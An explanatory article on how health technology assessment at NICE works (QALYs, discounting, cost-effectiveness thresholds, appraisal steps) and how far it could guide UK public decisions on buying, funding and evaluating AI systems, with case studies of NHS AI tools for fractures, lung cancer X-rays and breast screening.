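# Could health technology assessment guide public decisions about which AI systems to deploy?

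## How do health systems decide which treatments are worth paying for?

Health technology assessment (HTA) is a structured evaluation of a treatment, device or service, used to advise whether a health system should pay for it. Researchers collect evidence on a product's cost and its effects on patients, compare both with existing care, and present the results to a panel, which makes a recommendation. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999, does this work and advises the National Health Service (NHS), the country's tax-funded health system. Agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and much of Europe work similarly. The United States has no comparable government process.

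These agencies exist because health budgets are limited. When the NHS takes on a new medicine, it does not normally receive extra money to pay for it, so some other service has to shrink or grow more slowly. Economists call the lost benefit the opportunity cost. Jonathan Benger, NICE's chief executive, gave an example in evidence for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026). He said NICE had turned down some new dementia medicines because paying for them would have taken money from services that do more good for the same sum. He accepted that this feels very unfair to a patient who misses out, but defended it as fair to the population as a whole.

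Governments face a related choice about which AI systems to put to public use and with what money. HTA could help with that choice because it already compares very different things, such as hip replacements, medicines and GP appointments, on a single scale. Whether it would work depends on how the scale is built and how an agency uses it.

### The licence comes first

NICE judges whether a product improves on what the NHS already does by enough to justify the price, not whether it is safe enough to sell. In the UK a separate regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, licenses medicines based on their quality, safety and efficacy. A medical device, including software that counts as one, needs a safety mark (UKCA or CE). The regulator considers whether a product's benefits outweigh its harms.

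Regulatory review and appraisal can overlap. The NICE (2022) manual for technology appraisals, last revised in March 2026, allows a committee to meet, and even to issue draft guidance, before the regulator has finished. But NICE takes on a medicine only if it has been approved or should be by the time guidance is due, and it does not normally recommend any use outside the terms of that approval.

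### Building a QALY

To compare a cancer drug with a hearing aid, an agency needs to measure the benefits of both in the same unit. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health or an equivalent longer period in worse health. Analysts multiply the time a patient spends in each state of health by a quality weight, then add up the results. Full health has a weight of 1, death has a weight of 0, and a few very bad states have weights below 0.

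The weights come from two groups of people. The first is patients, who describe their health, usually on a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, patients pick one of five levels in each area, from no problems to extreme problems, which allows 3,125 combinations.

A sample of the public then supplies the values by choosing between imaginary lives. In one common method, a person compares ten years in a described state with a shorter time in full health, and the interviewer changes the shorter time until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state has a weight of 0.7 for that person. Statisticians fit a model to all the answers to estimate a weight for every combination, including those that nobody in the sample considered. The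 resulting table is called a "value set". NICE (2025) told its board that the plan for the latest UK set was to ask 1,200 people.

So the weights are survey results, and they change when researchers run a new survey. In August 2026 NICE replaced the older value set, which it had used since 2012, with the new one, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), an article from the ABPI, the pharmaceutical industry's trade body. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, expects the switch to favour treatments that lengthen life over those that improve its quality (*Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*). A drug with the same trial results can therefore look like better or worse value than it did a year earlier.

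Wailoo (2024), in *A guide to calculating severity shortfall for NICE evaluations*, gives the example of patients who fall ill at 20, have their quality of life halved by the illness, and die at 70. They can expect 50 years at a quality-of-life weight of 0.5, or 25 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). If they had stayed in full health until 80, they would have had 60 QALYs. A treatment that raised the weight to 0.6 without extending life would add five QALYs.

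There are assumptions in this arithmetic. Ten years at 0.5 count for exactly as much as five years at 1, and a QALY normally has the same value whoever receives it. NICE accepts that the first kind of assumption can fail in particular cases and asks for evidence when someone thinks it has. (Critics have deeper objections, mostly about fairness to disabled and older people, which need a discussion of their own.)

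Analysts have to estimate QALY gains with a model, because trials seldom last as long as a treatment's effects. The model extends the trial results, often over the patient's whole life. NICE expects analysts to test several scenarios, including one in which the benefit stops when the treatment does. Diagnostic tests require more inference, because few trials follow patients from a test result to their eventual health. Analysts therefore combine separate studies of how accurate the test is, how doctors change treatment because of it, and how the changed treatment affects patients. Weak evidence at any of these steps makes the final estimate less reliable, even if the test is accurate.

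### Discounting

A treatment may cost money today and bring most of its benefit in thirty years. Analysts account for the delay by discounting, giving costs and benefits less weight the later they occur. NICE discounts both at 3.5% a year, so a QALY gained in *t* years counts as 1 ÷ 1.035^*t* of a QALY today. A QALY gained in ten years counts as 0.71, and one gained in thirty years counts as 0.36.

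In a summary of proposed changes to its methods, NICE (2022) explained that it discounts future costs and benefits because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and spend money later. The standard rate followed Treasury recommendations, according to NICE's *Discounting of health benefits in special circumstances* (2011). A committee may consider a lower rate of 1.5% if patients would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment, and the treatment is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health for a very long time. At that rate, a QALY thirty years away is worth 0.64 of one today, nearly twice its value at the standard rate.

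NICE found evidence for lowering its general discount rate to 1.5%, but the standard rate is still 3.5%. One complication was that the discount rate and the spending limit depend on each other. O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe (2021), in *NICE's Discounting Review*, point out that NICE had noted in its own review that the limit might need to fall if the rate did, since a lower rate makes long-lasting treatments look better without increasing the budget. Anyone who borrows one of these numbers for another field should probably examine the other too.

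### From cost and QALYs to a verdict

The central figure in an appraisal is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra QALYs it gives, compared with current practice:

ICER = (cost of new option − cost of comparator) ÷ (QALYs with new option − QALYs with comparator)

The comparator is the existing practice against which the agency measures the new technology. NICE counts costs to the NHS and publicly funded social care, including any staff training and new equipment the product requires. It leaves lost working time out of the standard calculation.

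A hypothetical product costs £6,000 more per patient than current care and gives 0.25 more QALYs, perhaps by raising quality of life by 0.05 for five years (ignoring discounting). Its ICER is £6,000 ÷ 0.25, or £24,000 per QALY.

That figure means little until someone says how much a QALY is worth paying for. The threshold is the highest cost per QALY at which an agency will normally recommend a technology. With it, the analyst can work out the net health benefit, which is the QALYs gained minus the QALYs that the same money would have produced elsewhere:

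Net health benefit = extra QALYs − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

At a threshold of £25,000, the £6,000 would have bought 0.24 QALYs elsewhere in the health service. The invented product gives 0.25, so its net health benefit is 0.01 QALYs per patient, or between three and four days in full health. Across 10,000 patients, that comes to 100 QALYs. At a threshold of £35,000, the net benefit is about 0.08 QALYs per patient. At £20,000 it is minus 0.05, so paying for the product would leave the population less healthy overall.

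When there are only two options, the two formulas always agree, because a product that adds QALYs has a positive net health benefit exactly when its ICER is below the threshold. With more options, the ICER becomes easy to misread. Suppose an older product costs £3,000 more than current care and gives 0.20 QALYs, so its ICER is £15,000. The newer product should now be compared with the older one, and it adds 0.05 QALYs for a further £3,000, or £60,000 per QALY. That is above the threshold, even though the newer product's ICER against current care is only £24,000. Net health benefit also favours the older product, at 0.08 QALYs against 0.01 for the newer. NICE also recommends the measure for options that give slightly less health at a lower cost, where the ICER is a ratio of two negative numbers and is easy to misinterpret. If a cheaper service saves £2,000 and loses 0.05 QALYs, its net health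 benefit at £25,000 per QALY is 0.08 − 0.05, or 0.03, so the switch is worth making on these figures.

### The range that NICE applies

Since April 2026, NICE has used a threshold range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The government's decision to raise it was linked to a trade deal with the United States. The new range applies to technology appraisals, the type of guidance that obliges the NHS to pay for recommended treatments. NICE had not extended it to other guidance when it published its questions and answers on the change.

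Both ends of the range are flexible. Below £25,000, a committee normally recommends the product, and if it doesn't, it must explain its doubts about the model or the evidence. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must consider how certain the estimate is, whether the QALY has missed any benefits, and whether the product affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the higher the figure, the stronger the case must be. NICE says it uses a range because the right limit would be the opportunity cost of the care that the new product displaces, and it lacks complete information about the costs and QALYs of all competing programmes.

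For medicines, NICE gives more weight to QALYs gained by patients with severe disease. It measures severity by the future health that patients lose under current care, in two ways. Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs they lose compared with people of the same age and sex in the general population. Proportional shortfall is the share of their remaining QALYs that they lose. A young adult with a long disabling illness can have a high absolute shortfall, while an 85-year-old with a rapidly fatal illness may lose few QALYs but have a high proportional shortfall because those were nearly all that remained. The committee multiplies the QALY gain by the larger of the weights that the two measures give. The last column of the table shows how this changes the normal range.

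| Weight on QALYs gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall | Equivalent range per unweighted QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.85 | Under 12 QALYs | £25,000 to £35,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs | £30,000 to £42,000 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 QALYs | £42,500 to £59,500 |

In effect, the NHS will pay up to 20% or 70% more per QALY for these patients. Discounting also affects which weight applies. The patients in Wailoo's example lose 35 QALYs out of 60, which would put them well inside the top band without discounting. NICE requires the loss to be discounted at 3.5% a year, which reduces it to about 13 QALYs, enough only for the weight of 1.2.

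The weights can also reverse a recommendation. If the invented product cost £7,000 more instead of £6,000, its net health benefit at £25,000 per QALY would be minus 0.03 QALYs. With a weight of 1.2, the gain counts as 0.30 QALYs and the net benefit becomes plus 0.02. NICE acknowledges that a committee may then recommend a product that reduces total health, and defends this on the ethical ground that health gains for severely ill people deserve more weight. It does not yet apply the weights to "HealthTech", its term for devices, diagnostics and digital products. Committees appraising those products consider severity in discussion instead.

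Very rare diseases have their own programme, with a much higher limit that starts at £100,000 per QALY and can reach £300,000 for treatments that add 30 or more QALYs over a patient's life.

### One appraisal from start to finish

Suppose the invented product is a medicine with a licence on the way, and NICE has chosen to appraise it. NICE first drafts a scope, which sets out the patients, the comparators, the outcomes that matter and the point in a patient's care at which doctors would use the medicine. Companies, patient groups and professional bodies usually have 28 days to comment. The scope can greatly affect the result. In the two-product example above, changing the comparator raised the figure from £24,000 to £60,000.

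The company then submits its trial evidence and economic model. An independent external assessment group looks for errors and optimistic assumptions, and may rerun the model with its own assumptions. For HealthTech, the external group instead carries out the assessment itself, often of several rival products at once, and the companies answer requests for information.

Next the papers go to an appraisal committee, the independent panel that weighs evidence, models and testimony and makes the recommendation. Most meetings take place online, and the public can watch the first part, in which members question clinical experts, patients, the company and the assessment group. The committee then goes into private session to consider confidential prices and agree its decision, normally by consensus. NICE staff stay in the room but have no part in the decision. (How members turn all this into a judgement,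 and how well they withstand pressure, is a large subject in itself.)

Suppose the committee thinks the trial results are a little optimistic and puts the gain at 0.20 QALYs instead of 0.25. The ICER rises to £30,000 per QALY. The committee might still accept the medicine and explain why, restrict it to the patients who benefit most, or reject it. If it rejects the medicine, the company can offer a bigger discount, but would have to cut the extra cost from £6,000 to £5,000 to bring the ICER down to £25,000.

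If the draft recommendation is negative, or narrower than the company and the experts wanted, NICE normally publishes it for 28 days of comments, and the committee usually meets again. NICE then produces a final draft, which organisations with formal standing in the appraisal can appeal against. Patient groups sometimes appeal, though Benger told the Science and Technology Committee that this was a last resort. Once NICE publishes a positive recommendation, the NHS normally has three months to make funding available.

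Real appraisals can take much longer than this outline suggests. In *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*, Marshall (2026) reported in July that the makers of donanemab and lecanemab, which NICE had earlier rejected, were in talks with NICE after its committees had met for a fourth time to discuss the drugs.

NICE also has options between approval and refusal. It can let patients have a promising medicine for up to five years while the company gathers more data, or allow the use of a HealthTech product during a similar period without obliging the NHS to fund it. It can also ask for more research first. Outright refusals are fairly rare. NICE (2025) reports that it approves 91% of the medicines it evaluates, or about 70 a year. The refusals don't reflect much of the threshold's influence, because companies know the threshold in advance and often lower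 their prices to meet it.

### One product at a time

A medicine can be good value per patient and still strain the budget if many patients need it, so agencies also forecast the total cost to the payer each year, which is called a budget impact analysis. In England, if the forecast exceeds £40 million in any of a medicine's first three years, the NHS and the company begin price talks, and the NHS may ask for more time to phase the medicine in.

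These methods do not produce a ranked list of treatments. To rank every possible use of its money by cost per QALY and fund them in order, starting with the lowest, a health system would need to know the costs and effects of everything it does, and NICE says it does not have that information. Committees use a threshold instead, which represents the value of all the care not under appraisal. This lets a committee judge one product this month and an unrelated one the next without comparing the two. NICE ranks options only when they are alternatives within the same appraisal.

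The committee's recommendation also applies only to the use, patients and point in care that the scope describes. If a scanner or software product has five uses and the scope covers one, the committee makes a recommendation about that one and leaves the other four unassessed.

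## Which public decisions about AI resemble the decision to fund a treatment?

A minister who promises to prioritise the best uses of AI could mean any of four things. The government might buy AI systems for hospitals, courts or schools. It might give the developers of such systems subsidies, data or time on public computers. It might permit or forbid what private companies do with AI. Or it might choose which uses its experts should evaluate first, before it decides what to buy or forbid.

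NICE's decision rule requires a comparator, a fixed budget and a single payer. Without a fixed budget there is no opportunity cost, and the single payer both bears the cost and loses whatever else the money would have bought. The table gives a rough answer for each decision. Subsidies, computing time and data have separate rows because they run out in different ways.

| Decision | Fixed budget? | Single payer? | Defined comparator? |
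|---|---|---|---|
| Buying systems for public services | Usually | Usually | Yes: how staff do the job now |
| Allocating subsidies | Yes | Yes | Weak: what firms would have built without the money |
| Allocating public computing time | Yes, in processor-hours | Yes | Other projects waiting for the machine |
| Allocating access to public data | No: many teams can use the same data | Usually one holder | Weak |
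| Permitting or restricting private uses | No | No | Life without the use, or under present law |
| Choosing what to evaluate first | Yes, in experts' time | Yes: the evaluating body | Other topics in the queue |

### Permission and subsidy

Decisions about whether to permit a use of AI least resemble the decision to fund a treatment. A government spends almost nothing when it allows banks to use AI in lending, and it can allow many other uses without withdrawing that one, so it doesn't have to rank them. The gains and losses fall on banks, borrowers and third parties, so a measure of public spending per QALY would leave out most of what matters. Cost-benefit analysis, which expresses costs and all benefits in money, is more suitable because it can include effects on everyone.

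The nearest equivalent in health to permission to use an AI system is the licence. Laws that sort AI uses into tiers of risk serve a similar purpose. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published the recommendations of the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which concern this kind of permission.

Subsidies, like treatments, come out of a limited budget. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced £140 million for "strategic British AI firms" whose products the NHS will use (Pye 2026, *Budget 2026*). The comparator is difficult to establish because an analyst would have to estimate what those firms would have built without the money, and what the NHS would have bought from someone else. Healey also wanted sensitive data to stay under British control, an aim that QALYs do not measure.

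Computing time is closer to a health budget, because an hour on a public machine that goes to one research team is unavailable to another. The machine's owner could in principle rank projects by expected benefit per processor-hour, much as a health economist compares treatments by QALYs per pound, but few researchers can predict the benefit of a project that has not started. Data need much less rationing, because a hospital can give the same set of scans to ten teams without reducing what any of them receives. The hospital still has to consider privacy and the staff time needed to prepare the files.

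### The NHS as a buyer

Buying AI for public services looks most like NICE's usual work. In July 2026, for example, NHS England, the body that runs the health service, set out how it would spend £10 billion over three years in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*. The money is for all the service's technology, digital and data work, not just AI, and covers cyber security and a single record for each patient.

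The announcement led with two AI tools. One asks patients in the NHS App about their symptoms and directs them to a GP, a pharmacy, A&E or self-care advice. NHS England expects it to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the app by April 2028. The other listens to appointments and writes the notes, and will be used first in hospital outpatient appointments.

The programme meets the budget condition fairly well. Its spending ceiling came before the detailed plans. In *Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Karin Smyth (2025) put the allocation at up to £10 billion, which she called a rise of nearly 50% on current investment. The NHS is also the main payer, although hospitals and GP practices have their own budgets, so one may pay for a tool that saves money for another.

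A comparator exists too, since patients already telephone their GP and doctors already type notes. But little of the published evidence compares AI tools with these existing practices. At the Sussex practice that tried the triage tool, NHS England reported 29% fewer people queuing on the phone, with patient satisfaction maintained. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, noted that NHS England had published no further details of the pilot, including how many patients used the tool. An appraisal committee would want to know whether those patients were directed to the right care and whether any came to harm. It would also ask about other ways of shortening the queue, such as more receptionists or an ordinary online form. Pulse recalled that NHS England had in effect answered that question earlier in the year by saying the "money isn't there" to meet demand by other means. Even if that is true, a committee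 would expect to see the costs and results of the alternatives side by side.

### Forty-three billion pounds of benefit

NHS England said the £10 billion technology investment would generate £41 billion of benefits over a decade. *Miracles happen*, a Trust the Evidence newsletter article published soon afterwards, complained that there was no public analysis anyone could use to check the modelling. By August, when NHS England released a breakdown in *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS's technology* (2026), it had raised the figure to £43 billion.

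Each investment had a business case written to the standards of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. Analysts valued an hour of a clinician's time at what the NHS pays for it, avoided illness at the cost of treating it, and a tonne of carbon dioxide at a set price. They counted 261 benefits across seven programmes, then reduced the value of each by a percentage that reflected their confidence in it. Much of the total is staff time, and whether that time is worth its full cost to the public is a separate question.

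These reductions are large. For Frontline Productivity, the programme that includes AI notetaking, the confidence percentages run from 2% to 30%. NHS England's description implies that the published benefit of £15.3 billion is what remained after the reductions. If so, the analysts started with at least £51 billion. NHS England relied on experienced assessors and workshops for its valuations, and fairly small changes in their judgements could move the total by billions. It acknowledged that it was less confident about notetaking and AI triage, where the evidence is weaker, but said patients expect the NHS to adopt these technologies quickly.

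The programme went through a formal appraisal that was cautious in some respects, but an outsider cannot rank its parts by value for money. NHS England published a benefit for each part but not a cost, and it gave no separate total for AI. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a pound does more good in services for patients, including the app (£15.9 billion of benefit), or in shared patient records (£5.7 billion). Dividing the £43 billion of total benefit by the £10 billion of spending doesn't help much either, because the benefits run until 2036 and the tools will presumably still need paying for after the first three years.

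Even a reliable ratio of four to one would not show the opportunity cost, meaning what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. In the impact statement for its ten-year health plan, the government accepted in general that spending on new technology can displace investment in other services and harm the people who would have used them. TechUK, a trade body for technology companies, covered the statement in *Government 10 Year Health Plan impact statement*. But a business case that shows benefits above costs can pass without anything like NICE's threshold to quantify that loss.

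### Why medicines get more scrutiny

*AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, published in the medical journal The BMJ, criticised the announcement. It argued that decisions on this scale should be transparent and follow the evidence, and that the country already has ways to ensure this for new medicines: regulatory approval, assessment by NICE, an expectation of randomised trials before widespread use, and a clear separation of public and private interests. Digital products face far weaker standards of evidence, which leaves a gap in accountability, according to a summary by GMJ News, *NHS £10bn AI Investment Lacks Robust Evidence Framework, BMJ Analysis Finds* (2026).

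The complaint seems right about the triage tool. NHS England decided to roll it out nationally after what it called an initial trial at one practice with 23,000 patients. A company with comparable evidence for a new drug would struggle to get a positive recommendation from NICE. Most patients won't get the tool until 2027 or 2028, so NHS England could still choose at random which practices get it first and compare them with the rest.

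The comparison is less fair to the programme as a whole. A randomised trial of better cyber security would be slow and hard to interpret, and NICE isn't expected to appraise hospital internet connections. NICE already has committees and methods for digital health products. The main difference between these products and medicines is how they are selected for assessment. A pricing agreement between the government and the drug industry determines which medicines NICE selects, and NICE's board decides only which ones to leave out. A digital product is assessed only if somebody picks it from a long list of candidates.

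This may be changing. In April 2026 NICE began consulting on how it would propose devices and digital products to the health secretary for the kind of appraisal that medicines receive, though someone would still have to choose which products to appraise.

### How agencies choose what to assess

Every HTA agency has more candidates than it can assess. A typical agency collects suggestions from companies, clinicians and its own searches, removes those outside its remit, and compares the rest on the burden of disease, the likely effect on health and the money involved. A health ministry often makes the final choice, but in Norway a forum of hospital trusts and central authorities does. Slovak law requires an assessment of any health technology with a budget impact above €1.5 million. A similar rule for digital products in England would almost certainly cover the national rollouts of AI triage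 and notetaking, though critics of the Slovak law worry that the agency will have more work than its staff can handle.

NICE used to choose topics through several separate processes. In 2024 it set up a central prioritisation board, which NICE says includes staff from its guidance teams, clinical and social care advisers, and external lay members. NICE's *Prioritising our guidance topics* sets out a single framework for all topics except medicines, with criteria that include health and care need, the available evidence, health inequalities and environmental sustainability. In one 2026 progress report, NICE counted only 22 selection decisions, which sent nine topics to its programme for devices and digital products.

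Before settling the framework, NICE had a research agency run five workshops with 56 members of the public in November and December 2023, as Shah and Murray describe in *Focusing on What Matters Most*. The participants, who knew little about NICE at the start, supported all six areas it proposed to consider but thought need and evidence mattered most. They took a broad view of need, which included the number of people affected, the severity of the condition, the burden on unpaid carers, the experience of care and people's ability to contribute to society. They also wanted NICE to consider evidence from everyday practice and from other countries, and to be open about which measures of need it had used.

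Much of this would transfer to AI outside health. A group of citizens could discuss whether a backlog in the courts or a shortage of teachers is the greater need, and officials could publish the measures they used. But need alone is a poor guide to what an agency should evaluate, because an evaluation is worth its cost only if the result could change a decision. Suppose a department plans to spend £5 million a year on an AI system, and there is a 20% chance that a £200,000 evaluation would correctly show it to be useless. The expected saving is £1 million a year if the department would then drop the system, but zero if it would buy the system anyway, however serious the problem the system addresses.

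### NICE sorts its own AI tools

NICE has also had to decide which uses of AI to test in its own work of producing guidance. Yosef, Merchant and colleagues, in *NICE's approach to triaging AI use cases*, presented at a health economics conference in November 2026, describe a sorting tool that has four dimensions:

- Impact is what the AI would improve, such as time saved or greater accuracy.
- Prevalence is how often staff carry out the task.
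- Readiness covers the maturity of the product and the willingness of the organisation to use it.
- Risk includes operational and legal problems.

Impact and prevalence together determine whether a use has low, medium or high priority. Readiness affects only when NICE will assess a use, and risk affects only how, so neither can rule a use out. For example, a hypothetical product that screens research papers for relevance would get a high priority because almost every appraisal involves that task. If the software were unreliable, NICE would assess it later. If it raised a difficult copyright question, NICE would test it under tighter conditions without lowering its priority.

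NICE has used the tool to sort more than 90 applications. Those given priority go through a small feasibility study, then shadow testing, in which software typically runs alongside the normal process without affecting the result. The people NICE consulted wanted weak ideas to fail quickly. Yosef and colleagues do not report how many applications passed, so it is too early to say whether the sorting selects applications that succeed.

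Combining impact with prevalence is a rougher version of multiplying the net health benefit per patient by the number of patients. But the tool leaves out cost and has no common unit, so it cannot show how many medium-priority uses are worth one high-priority use. It is probably good enough for a first sort of 90 ideas, since a full economic model of each would cost more than most of the mistakes it prevented.

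The treatment of risk makes sense for choosing what to evaluate, because testing a risky product in controlled conditions does not expose the public to it. A risky product that people are likely to use anyway may deserve an earlier test. The same rule would be a mistake for buying, because whoever decides on deployment has to be able to refuse a product as too risky. A colleague can correct an error in a draft literature review, but an error in a system that assesses benefit claims can leave a family without money.

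### Portfolios and frameworks

The UK government has tried a different approach, running several AI projects at once across departments. *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes how officials identified many possible uses of AI and chose the ones they thought most promising. One project drafts the summaries that hospital patients need before they can go home, another turns old planning documents into digital data, and a third is a chatbot for the government's website. Teams look for promising technology, pilot it and expand what works, and the Government Digital Service expects some projects to stop.

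NICE mostly judges evidence that other people have gathered, while the exemplar teams have to produce their own. That suits software that is cheap to try and easy to withdraw. The obvious comparator for each pilot is how staff did the job before. But the Government Digital Service's account does not explain what made a use "promising", or how badly a project must perform before officials halt it. Exemplar teams would benefit from a pass mark like NICE's threshold, agreed before the pilot starts and anyone has a result to defend.

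The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, has proposed a framework for health ministries in *Where Do I Start?* (Harvard, McLauchlan and colleagues, 2026). The framework sorts uses of AI into six domains, from diagnostics to administration, with 23 sub-categories, but does not rank them. The ranking came later, when the institute worked with Rwanda. Officials there first listed the health system's main problems, such as a shortage of specialists, and matched them to types of AI. They then judged possible products on feasibility, impact, scalability and fit with the national health plan. Diagnostics, decision support for clinicians and data analysis came out as early priorities. The paper gives no scores or weights for the four criteria, and cost-effectiveness is not among them, so another team could follow the same steps and defend a different list.

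One advantage of starting from the problem is that the answer need not involve AI. The Health Foundation, a British charity, argues that policymakers should first ask for the most effective and cost-effective way to fix the problem, which amounts to choosing the comparator properly. The charity also worries that many small pilots across the NHS may achieve little without good evaluation, and asks whether a central body should offer a "one and done" evaluation service to reduce duplication. A shared service could establish once how accurate a product is and what it costs. Each hospital would still need to check how its own staff use the product and what it replaces, because those depend on the deployment as well as the software.

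## What has been learned from assessing AI in health care?

NICE judges AI products by the same standard as other health technologies. The main difference is that it plans to assess AI products more than once, because they often arrive with little evidence and then change quickly.

NICE's *Lifecycle approach to guidance development* describes three stages. Early use assessment is for promising products that have the regulator's approval but too little evidence for a firm verdict. A NICE committee can let the NHS use such a product for a fixed period while the company collects data, or restrict it to research. At the routine use stage, the committee decides whether the evidence justifies adoption across the NHS. Existing use assessment covers products that hospitals already buy widely, and helps them judge which are worth the price. Benger told the Science and Technology Committee that the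 gap between the first two stages had been three years, which he thought too long, and that NICE was shortening it. He also said that at the last stage NICE sometimes identifies older technology the NHS can drop to make room for something newer.

NICE has also changed what a medical device must achieve to be recommended. Until recently, it had to save the NHS money. A device that cost an extra £10 per patient and added 0.01 QALYs would have failed that test, even though £1,000 per QALY is far better value than most new medicines. In February 2025 NICE proposed dropping the requirement and judging all such products on cost-effectiveness, according to Digital Health's *NICE consults on changes to its HealthTech programme* (2025). NICE's current manual follows that approach.

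Hospitals are free to ignore most guidance on devices and software. The exception is guidance from the new National HealthTech Access Programme, which extends the appraisals used for medicines to a few high-impact technologies. Products that NICE recommends through it get the same three-month funding mandate as medicines. In February 2026 NICE announced the first two topics, one of which is AI that helps pathologists find prostate and breast cancer in tissue samples. The mandate may achieve less than intended, since Benger acknowledged that the NHS does not always supply medicines on time under the same rule.

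### A favourable decision: broken bones

In urgent care, a nurse or doctor usually looks at an X-ray first and decides on treatment. A radiologist or specialist radiographer gives the definitive report, sometimes days or weeks later. Several companies sell software that marks possible fractures for the first reader. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) assessed five of these products, comparing their use with the same member of staff reading the X-ray without AI.

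The assessors found 16 studies. In most, software helped readers find a larger share of fractures (sensitivity) without reducing the share of unbroken bones they correctly cleared (specificity). For example, emergency physicians' sensitivity rose from 61% to 74% with a product called BoneView. With two rival products, readers' sensitivity rose from 74% to 83% and from 79% to 94%.

None of the studies took place in a British urgent care centre. Most used old X-rays, which the readers assessed without seeing the patient or the case notes. Clinical experts also told the committee that unaided readers did worse in the studies than they would at work, where estimates of missed or delayed fractures run from about 3% to 10% of cases. The benefit of the software depends on how many fractures staff already find. Software that raises the number found from 61 to 74 of every 100 adds 13, but it could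 add at most seven if staff already found 93.

The external assessment group built a simple model for the wrist and hand, the ankle and foot, and the hip. Some companies had not supplied prices, so the group assumed £1 per scan. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, three of the products had a positive net health benefit, but in most cases the 95% confidence interval included zero, so the products might have had no benefit or a negative one. The gain in QALYs was tiny, but the committee thought the model understated this gain because it counted only pain and a second visit as consequences of a missed fracture, when a delay can also mean surgery. By contrast, the model overstated the harm of a false hip fracture diagnosis, because it sent patients straight to an operation that a further scan would normally prevent.

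A fourth product, Rayvolve, had a negative net health benefit because it raised too many false alarms in the study that supplied the model's figures. Its maker said the study had used an outdated version. The committee looked at a second study with better results and accepted that Rayvolve, too, might be cost-effective.

NICE allowed the NHS to use four of the products for two years. The companies must have agreements in place to collect evidence on accuracy, costs, referrals and software failures, and must report to NICE every year. NICE can withdraw the guidance if they don't. The committee also suggested that staff read each X-ray before looking at the software's result, to limit over-reliance. NICE restricted the fifth product, qMSK, to research because nobody had compared staff using it with staff working unaided.

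### An unfavourable decision: lung cancer

The second, older case is software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays requested by GPs. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) covers 14 products. The comparator was a radiologist or reporting radiographer working without AI. The need was real because a shortage of these specialists delays reports and therefore the CT scans that follow.

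The assessors found no study that compared specialists with and without the software in patients known to have been referred by a GP. When they widened the search, they found 11 studies, all based on past X-rays. Only one clearly involved GP patients, and it tested the software on its own, which is not how the NHS would use it. They found no evidence for ten of the products.

Where the patients came from matters because GPs mostly request these X-rays to rule out cancer. Patients in hospital are more likely to have cancer, often at a later stage that is easier to see. Software that does well with hospital patients could miss early disease in GP patients, or lead to CT scans for many healthy people. The committee also saw no evidence that the software made reading X-rays faster.

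Without accuracy figures, the assessors could not calculate an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. They designed a structure for a future model and estimated what the software would cost, but they had no data on whether it would save or use other resources. The committee restricted every product to research. Hospitals already using one could continue only within a proper evaluation and alongside a clinician's review.

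The two sets of evidence had similar weaknesses, since neither came from the setting where the NHS would use the software. The fracture studies at least compared staff with and without AI, and mostly showed an improvement with it. The likely consequences of a mistake also differed. A radiologist later checks the urgent care X-ray and can catch a missed fracture, whereas a missed lung cancer may progress before anyone finds it, and false alarms could overload CT services. The committee relied more on its reasoning about those consequences than on any cost per QALY in making the two decisions.

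### Trials with real patients

While the committee was considering chest X-rays, researchers were running a randomised trial called LungIMPACT in five English NHS trusts. The software flagged abnormal X-rays so that radiologists could read them first. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, announced in March that radiologists reported sooner but that the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly. The trial changed only the order in which radiologists read the images, so a patient whose report arrived early may still have waited for a CT scan.

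Three months later the UK government promised £20 million to put chest X-ray AI in every NHS trust in England by 2029. Its *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* called the technology "proven" and said more than four million patients had already received a faster diagnosis or all-clear. The supporting figure, reported in Pulse's *Chest X-ray AI tool to be rolled out across NHS*, was that radiologists now analyse X-rays in an average of four days, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". The average for all X-rays should be shorter than the time for the most complex ones, with or without AI. Both numbers also describe the wait for a report, and LungIMPACT had found that this wait could get shorter without patients being diagnosed any sooner.

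The government may still be right about the software. LungIMPACT tested prioritisation, but a tool that also helps radiologists notice tumours could find more cancers, even if it doesn't find them sooner after the X-ray. A quicker all-clear also helps anxious patients. But about half of trusts already had the technology by June 2026, while NICE still advised hospitals to use it only for research or under evaluation. Earlier that year, ministers had referred the same use to NICE for the access programme, subject to further evidence.

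The case for AI is stronger in breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two methods of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked any suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

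Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. The investigators therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and are often tumours that screening missed. In results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results met the trial's standard for showing that the AI-supported method was no worse.

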